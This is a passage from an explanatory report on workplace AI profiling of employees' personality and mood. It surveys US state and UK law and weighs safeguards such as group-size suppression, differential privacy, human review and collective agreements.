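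Employers must also notify workers when they use AI for these decisions, but the law doesn't specify what the notice should contain (Foley & Lardner's *Illinois Takes Aim at Artificial Intelligence in Employment*). In May 2026, the state's civil rights agency opened a consultation on detailed rules (Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2026)). The rules would have required employers to explain how they used the technology and what kinds of data it considered, according to Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Proposes Notice Rules for AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The agency withdrew the proposal in June and cancelled the hearing, but the duty to notify remains (Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026)). For now, an employer might comply by saying only that it uses AI, without telling Maria about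 her neuroticism score.

#### Colorado

Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, would have required employers to take steps to prevent discrimination by algorithms, but it never took effect. The AI company xAI challenged it, and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). In May the state replaced it with a narrower law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which focuses on notice and review.

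Suppose the company cuts Maria's bonus in March 2027, partly because of her profile. It must have told her beforehand, if only through a prominent public notice, that it uses such software. Within 30 days of the decision, it must explain in plain language what it decided and what part the software played. She can then ask where the data came from and have a person reconsider the decision. That person must be trained to review the decision and have the authority to change it, and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply default to the software's output.

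These rights have large gaps. The company has to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Maria can correct a transcript that attributes a colleague's outburst to her, but the law does not require the company to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations", which make up nearly all of a personality profile. The company also does not have to tell her that the profile exists if it never makes a decision about her job or pay.

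Colorado's law exempts tools that only summarise information for a person to review, unless they produce a score or "other inference" that materially influences the outcome. A tool that calls Maria defensive in a meeting summary could lose the exemption if the summary affects her bonus. In August, the attorney general's office published a first draft of rules on what counts as material influence, and it held a hearing on 26 October (Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). It must adopt final rules by 1 January.

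Enforcement is likely to be light. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation before facing enforcement. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, enough for less than half of one employee's time. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports that the office plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The Chamber complains that this promise isn't binding and wants a delay of at least a year.

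#### California

California has two sets of regulations. The civil-rights regulations apply existing discrimination law to automated systems, including software that measures personality or analyses word choice in online interviews. Employers must keep the related data for four years. If a worker sues, the court can consider whether the employer tested the system for bias. Under the same regulations, an automated assessment that elicits information about a disability may be an illegal medical inquiry. This is close to the argument in *Karraker*, although software that reads Maria's old messages doesn't strictly elicit information from her.

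The privacy regulations come closest to regulating the profile itself. A business must carry out a risk assessment if it systematically observes workers and uses software to infer things such as their performance, reliability, behaviour or mental health, even if it makes no decision based on those inferences. For practices that began before 2026, it has until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment. But the assessment is mainly an internal document, and Maria has no right to read it.

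From 1 January 2027, California will also require businesses to give notice before they use automated technology for significant decisions about workers, explain the result on request, and offer an opt-out or, in some cases, an appeal to a person. These duties apply only if the technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. A company can avoid them by having a manager who understands the score, considers other information and has the authority to disagree. Colorado's rules would apply even if the score only influenced the manager. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls the two states' thresholds "vastly different".

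### Failed bills and federal override

California came close to restricting inference more directly. An early version of SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", would have banned employers from using automated systems to predict or infer workers' personality, emotional state or intentions. Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting to its broad restrictions and unfocused notice requirements. Another bill, AB 1221, would have banned workplace surveillance tools that use emotion recognition, but stalled in committee that year.

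Federal politicians have also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal those laws, but the lawsuits can make them expensive to defend. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* describes Colorado's original law as a prime target of the administration. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could still delay the replacement, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan expected both the Colorado and California rules to start on time.

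### The United Kingdom

If Maria worked in Leeds, UK data protection law would apply as soon as the software processed her messages, even if no one used the results to make a decision about her. As in the EU, her employer would have to justify the profiling and tell her about it.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, published guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023. It covers contractors and gig workers as well as employees. It advises employers to do the following:

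- avoid relying on consent in most cases,
- assess the impact on privacy before starting any monitoring that is likely to pose a high risk,
- consult workers or their representatives, unless there is a good reason not to,
- monitor people secretly only in exceptional circumstances, such as a suspected crime.

The guidance isn't binding, but it indicates how the regulator would judge a complaint.

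In October 2022, the ICO's deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, warned about emotion analysis technologies, saying, "They may not work yet, or indeed ever." The warning named sentiment analysis as well as face and gait analysis, so it applies to text, which the EU's ban does not cover. Bonner said the ICO had not yet seen any emotion AI that satisfied data protection law. The warning is not a ban, however, and an employer can still argue that its own product is better.

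Other British laws partly overlap with the American ones. The Equality Act 2010 bans indirect discrimination, the British counterpart of disparate impact, and applies to employers of any size. Regulations from 2010 ban blacklists compiled to help employers discriminate against union members and activists. A list of people who software predicts will support a union might not count as a blacklist if they have not yet joined a union or taken part in its activities.

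#### Automated decisions after the 2025 reform

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the British version of Article 22 of the GDPR, with effect from February 2026. Until then, employers could let software alone make significant decisions only under the same exceptions as in the EU. Employers can now usually rely on their legitimate interests instead, but they must tell the worker about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene.

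The stricter approach still applies to sensitive data. If a decision relies even partly on data about health or union membership, the employer needs explicit consent or a specific legal justification. Maria's employer could therefore more easily automate a bonus decision based on her neuroticism score than one based on the depression flag, though a worker could argue that a high neuroticism score is also information about health.

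In both versions, the special safeguards do not apply if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. The new act requires anyone judging this to consider how far the decision depends on profiling. If a score sets a call-centre worker's bonus and a supervisor only clicks "approve", the worker therefore has a good case that software made the decision. If the supervisor listens to the calls first, the worker has to rely on her general rights to see her data, correct factual errors and object to the processing.

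### The two countries compared

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Is the inference itself restricted? | Only some inferences, such as mental illness under the ADA and dishonesty in Massachusetts. Most personality and mood scores are legal. | There is no ban, but every inference about an identifiable worker needs a legal basis and must be fair and necessary. The rules are stricter for health and union membership. |
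| Must the worker be told? | It depends on the state, and usually only if the profile feeds into a decision about the worker. | Yes, with narrow exceptions, even if no decision follows. |
| Can the worker contest the result? | Mostly by suing for discrimination. Colorado and California add a limited right to human review from January 2027. | She can object to the profiling and ask for factual errors to be corrected. She can demand human review of a significant decision only if software alone made it. |

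## Which safeguards reduce the harms?

Many workplace profiles are legal, so workers' protection often depends on how vendors design their products and what employers agree to. The most reliable safeguard is not to make the inference, which leaves no score that could be wrong, leak or influence a manager. Most other safeguards limit the damage after software has made a profile.

### Not making the inference

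A vendor can switch off inferences about people's feelings for every customer, as Microsoft did with Copilot, its AI assistant, in Teams meetings. From December 2024, administrators could stop chosen users from getting answers about participants' emotions or performance, and in March 2026 Microsoft extended the block to everyone, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Teams Suppresses Sentiments in Meeting Chats* (2026). Copilot no longer answers questions such as who made the most positive contribution. But a manager who can copy the transcript can paste it into another chatbot and ask there, so the employer also needs a rule that covers all software.

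An employer that wants some scores can limit which traits the software assesses. Shang and colleagues found that, across people, ASPECT's ratings correlated with self-ratings at 0.43 for humour but −0.26 for thoughtfulness, so people who considered themselves thoughtful tended to get lower scores for it. With 20 participants, the negative correlation may be due to chance, but it gives no reason to score thoughtfulness. The researchers suggest mapping which traits can be detected in each kind of data. An employer should also ask whether the job requires the trait, as programming, for example, doesn't require humour.

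Employers could often just ask people how they are. Granger, the Qualtrics psychologist, told *Human Resources Director* that employers should prove they act on survey answers before collecting data passively.

Deleting recordings early prevents later reuse. If a company deletes transcripts after two weeks, nobody can go back through 90 days of meetings to build a profile. The deletion rule has to cover scores too, or software could score each meeting before its transcript is deleted. Stoller reports that some organisations keep summaries instead of full transcripts, or give hosts a "kill switch" for sensitive moments. Microsoft's *Copilot in Teams meetings* describes a similar control that turns off Copilot, the recording and the transcript together.

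Vendors have been more reluctant to store less data by default. Microsoft planned to run Copilot in new Teams meetings without saving a transcript unless someone asked for one (Microsoft, 2025), but it dropped the plan in May (Microsoft, 2026).

Deleting recordings can also hurt workers. If a summary includes a promise that a worker never made, she will find the error harder to dispute once the recording is gone. A reasonable compromise is to keep the recording for a short fixed period, let participants correct the summary, and then delete the recording.

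### Processing on the worker's own device

If software builds a profile on a worker's laptop and only she can open it, she can learn how she comes across without her manager learning it too. ASPECT only partly worked this way. The application ran on participants' laptops, but it used o1 for all the inferences, and o1 doesn't run on a laptop, so the text must have gone to a server. Shang and colleagues say participants knew their data stayed "within enterprise boundaries", but participants still had to trust the enterprise. A smaller model could run entirely on the laptop, perhaps with some loss of accuracy.

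Microsoft says that only the worker can see her personal insights in Viva Insights, its tool for analysing work patterns. This stops a curious manager from looking at them, as long as Microsoft and her employer keep the restriction in place.

Even when all the processing happens on the worker's laptop, the data still includes colleagues' words, because the software needs them to interpret hers. "Great idea" may be sincere or sarcastic depending on what came before it, and the evidence that one ASPECT participant was funny was that colleagues laughed. The application could replace names with labels, but the worker would usually recognise "Colleague B". Deleting the excerpts after scoring would prevent her from checking the evidence.

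A worker could also use the same transcripts to profile her manager or a rival without anyone knowing. The employer still has its own copy of the messages, so on-device processing protects the worker from the employer only if the employer agrees not to build its own profile.

### Reporting only on groups

Survey companies have long hidden the results of small groups, and an employer can apply the same rule to mood scores. Microsoft's *Understand Viva Glint confidentiality and suppression in reports* says that Glint, its staff survey product, by default hides scores for groups with fewer than five respondents and comments for groups with fewer than ten. Microsoft chose five partly because Glint publishes three figures for each group, each of which gives a clue about individual answers. Administrators can lower the minimum to three or four, according to Microsoft's *Manage Viva Glint confidentiality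 thresholds*. Gallup's default minimum is four (*Are there times when I won’t receive a report*).

A minimum group size stops a manager from looking up one person's score, but the manager may still be able to calculate it. Suppose a team of five has an average mood score of 3.4. One person leaves, nobody else's score changes, and the average rises to 3.6. The team's total was 5 × 3.4 = 17 and is now 4 × 3.6 = 14.4, so the person who left had a score of 2.6. A minimum of five would hide the second average, but the manager could still do the same calculation when a team of six becomes a team of five.

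Rounding gives some protection. If the software rounds both averages to one decimal place, the leaver's score could be anywhere from about 2.15 to 3.05. In a team of 50, the same rounding would hide the score completely. Other people's scores also change from month to month, which makes the leaver's score even harder to work out.

Subtraction between groups can also reveal a person's score. Ellis's *Confidentiality Protections in Reporting*, written for the survey company Culture Amp, describes a company of eight people that scores 85% overall, while its seven technical staff score 90%. The software hides the score of the only person in the legal team, but 8 × 85 − 7 × 90 = 50, so that person scored 50%.

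Culture Amp addresses this by also hiding the next smallest group. In one of its examples, it hides the women's results as well to protect the only non-binary respondent. Glint has a similar rule but makes an exception when the second group has at least 400 respondents, which is reasonable because rounding hides one person in a group that large. Glint's protection against isolating a hidden group with search filters is off unless an administrator switches it on.

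Comparing a group's average score before and after one person joins or leaves can reveal that person's score. To prevent this, software can withhold a new average until several people have joined or left. It can also add random noise. Differential privacy, the strictest version of this, guarantees that changing one person's score changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

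The noise has to be large enough to hide the largest change one person could make to the average, which is 4/*n* for scores from 1 to 5 in a group of *n* people. With ε = 1, one person's data can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most about 2.7, and the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2 × 4/*n*.

| Group size | Most that one person can change the average | Typical size of the noise |
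|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.13 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The average for a team of five would be practically useless, while the average for a department of 200 would lose almost no accuracy. The guarantee also weakens with each report. Twelve monthly reports at ε = 1 add up to ε = 12 in the worst case, which allows a factor of more than 160,000. Microsoft's *Differential privacy*, which describes an older version of Viva Insights, promises that no manager can learn anything definite about an individual from the noisy figures, but doesn't give the ε needed to judge how strong the protection is.

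A minimum group size cannot hide a unanimous result. If a team averages 1 on a scale of 1 to 5, everyone in it scored 1. The individual data also still exist after averaging. According to Microsoft's *Customize Viva Insights privacy settings*, reports have a minimum group size of at least five, but analysts can also get data with one unnamed row per person. An unusual job or working pattern could identify someone in those rows. Where the employer allows it, workers can remove their behavioural data from the rows, but not from the group figures.

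### Showing workers the evidence

A worker needs to see her profile before she can correct it. When ASPECT's participants could check the quotations behind each rating, they rejected the model's score about a third of the time. A correction is useful only if it reaches every copy of the score and any performance rating based on it. Shang and colleagues suggest keeping a record of each version, which would let a worker prove that her manager had used the wrong one.

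Checking profiles takes time, however. The ASPECT sessions lasted two hours, including a questionnaire and a separate test of AI-written replies. If reviewing a profile took an hour, a firm of 1,000 people would spend 1,000 working hours on each round of reviews. This is another reason to score fewer traits.

The software should also show when it has little evidence for a trait. ASPECT displayed the number of examples behind each trait, so participants could see which traits had few. Replacing a default low score with "not enough evidence" would be better still.

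An accurate margin of error would make many personality scores look useless. If a score correlates with the true trait at 0.3, knowing it multiplies the uncertainty about a person by √(1 − 0.3²), a reduction of about 5%. Assuming a bell curve, the 95% range for a worker with an average score runs from the 3rd to the 97th percentile of the workforce. Managers who saw that range would probably take the score less seriously, though that still needs testing.

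### Testing before use

An employer should know how accurate a tool is, and for whom, before using it to score anyone. Validation should use messages and workers similar to the employer's own, and a bias audit should compare errors between groups. Both need more people than many employers have. A study needs about 194 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2 at the usual significance level. To have the same chance of detecting a gap of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups, it needs about 175 people in each, and auditors still have to establish that the gap comes from the software rather than a real difference.

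Smaller employers therefore have to rely on vendors, who have a reason to publish flattering results. Outside researchers can find problems that no single customer would notice. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* describes a study of four million job applications to 150 employers, all assessed by one vendor's tool. The study found that such tools increased racial bias and repeatedly rejected the same people. There is no comparable study of workplace profiling, and there will not be one unless vendors or employers give researchers access.

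An audit also applies only to the version tested, so someone needs to repeat the audit if the vendor replaces the underlying language model.

### Human review

Employers often say that a person makes the final decision. This protects workers only if the person notices when the software is wrong, and experiments on hiring suggest that people often don't.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose job candidates for interview, sometimes with advice from a simulated AI that favoured one racial group. People chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no advice or unbiased advice, but chose the favoured group up to 90% of the time when the advice was biased. The biased advice sometimes swayed even people who thought it was poor. Taking a test of unconscious bias beforehand increased the selection of candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes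 by 13%. The candidates were equally qualified by design, which gave participants little reason to disagree with the AI, so a manager who knows the worker should do better.

Experienced professionals deferred much less to the AI in a European Commission experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The 1,411 participants worked in HR or banking in Italy and Germany and chose between pairs of applicants. When the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

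Participants were no more likely to reject bad advice than good advice. They followed the AI just as often when it used gender and nationality as when it ignored both, although the researchers had warned them that an AI using these traits could lead them to discriminate. The AI that used them favoured men, and its users' choices shifted against women. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the software.

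Evidence on whether human review improves automated decisions is mixed. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites research by Hoffman and colleagues in 15 service firms, where managers who overruled the software more often tended to make worse hires. But *Human, Algorithm, or Both* (2026) found that recruiters on a real platform produced lists that were fairer to both genders than the AI's, and that more deliberation made them fairer still. The benefit of human review probably depends on how good the software is and what information the reviewer has that the software lacks.

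A manager could assess a worker's performance before seeing the profile score, so that the score can't anchor the assessment. The employer should also track how often managers disagree with the software. If the software correctly places 56 of every 100 people in the upper or lower half for some trait, and a manager accepts 95 of those 100 labels, at least 39 of the accepted labels are wrong.

### Negotiated limits

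Unions and works councils can bargain for limits that individual workers couldn't safely demand. In Denmark, the cleaning platform Hilfr and the union 3F reached an agreement in 2024 that makes Hilfr responsible for its algorithms' decisions. Hilfr must explain and justify those decisions, and workers can contest them through the national system for labour disputes, according to Eurofound's *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* (2025). The agreement also lets the union put a link on the platform to a "digital clubhouse" where workers can talk without the employer watching. Profiling threatens workers' early conversations about complaints, and the clubhouse protects them.

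German agreements cover larger companies but are often vaguer. Eurofound describes an IBM agreement on how the company introduces, operates and expands IT systems, including AI. It also describes a Deutsche Telekom manifesto under which AI must not harm employees' safety, health or fundamental rights. A works council would find it easier to enforce a ban on emotion scores than to prove harm to a fundamental right. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, offers unions guidance on negotiating restrictions on emotion detection. IG Metall, the German metalworkers' union, suggests asking why the employer needs each piece of data. For example, a signed document needs a date but rarely the place of signing.

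German works councils' right to approve monitoring software also covers systems the employer installed before the council existed, and councils can seek injunctions, according to Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026).

The CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), written for employers, warns that a bad agreement can lock a company into terms that are hard to uphold. It also says that works councils that help introduce AI report higher acceptance and smoother workflows. The association's *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026) recommends rules for categories of use, such as profiling, rather than for named products. This would suit workers too, because an employer couldn't escape the limits by switching vendors.

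Eurofound reports that only 20% of service-sector unions surveyed in 32 European countries said they had an agreement that addressed AI.

### Employers' objections

The objection that safeguards cost too much applies mainly to audits and human review, since leaving a mood score switched off costs nothing. Targeted checks can make review cheaper. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tested a method that ranks individual hiring decisions by how strongly bias seems to have affected them. Reviewing the top-ranked 5% of decisions found 55% of the candidates harmed by bias, compared with 6% for a random sample. A similar method might work for workplace scores, though it would miss any kind of bias it wasn't designed to detect.

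**Security.** Companies have to look for fraud, stolen passwords and leaks. Software can search messages for a customer's bank details without estimating which workers are resentful. Because so few workers plan to steal data, a tool that looks for resentment would produce almost nothing but false alarms. An alert when somebody copies the customer database to a private account would be more useful and much less intrusive.

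Some employers also can't delete messages early. Financial firms often have to keep communications about trades for years, and a company that expects a lawsuit may have to preserve evidence. These employers can still restrict who may search the archive and ban its use for profiling.

A worker who reports harassment after six months may need messages that a two-week deletion rule would have destroyed. For investigations, a restricted archive is the better safeguard. HR could search it only after a specific complaint, for the people and dates involved, and with approval from someone outside their line of management. Every search would be recorded. The accused worker should normally see the messages and be able to explain their context. The investigator can read them too, so a personality score would add very little.
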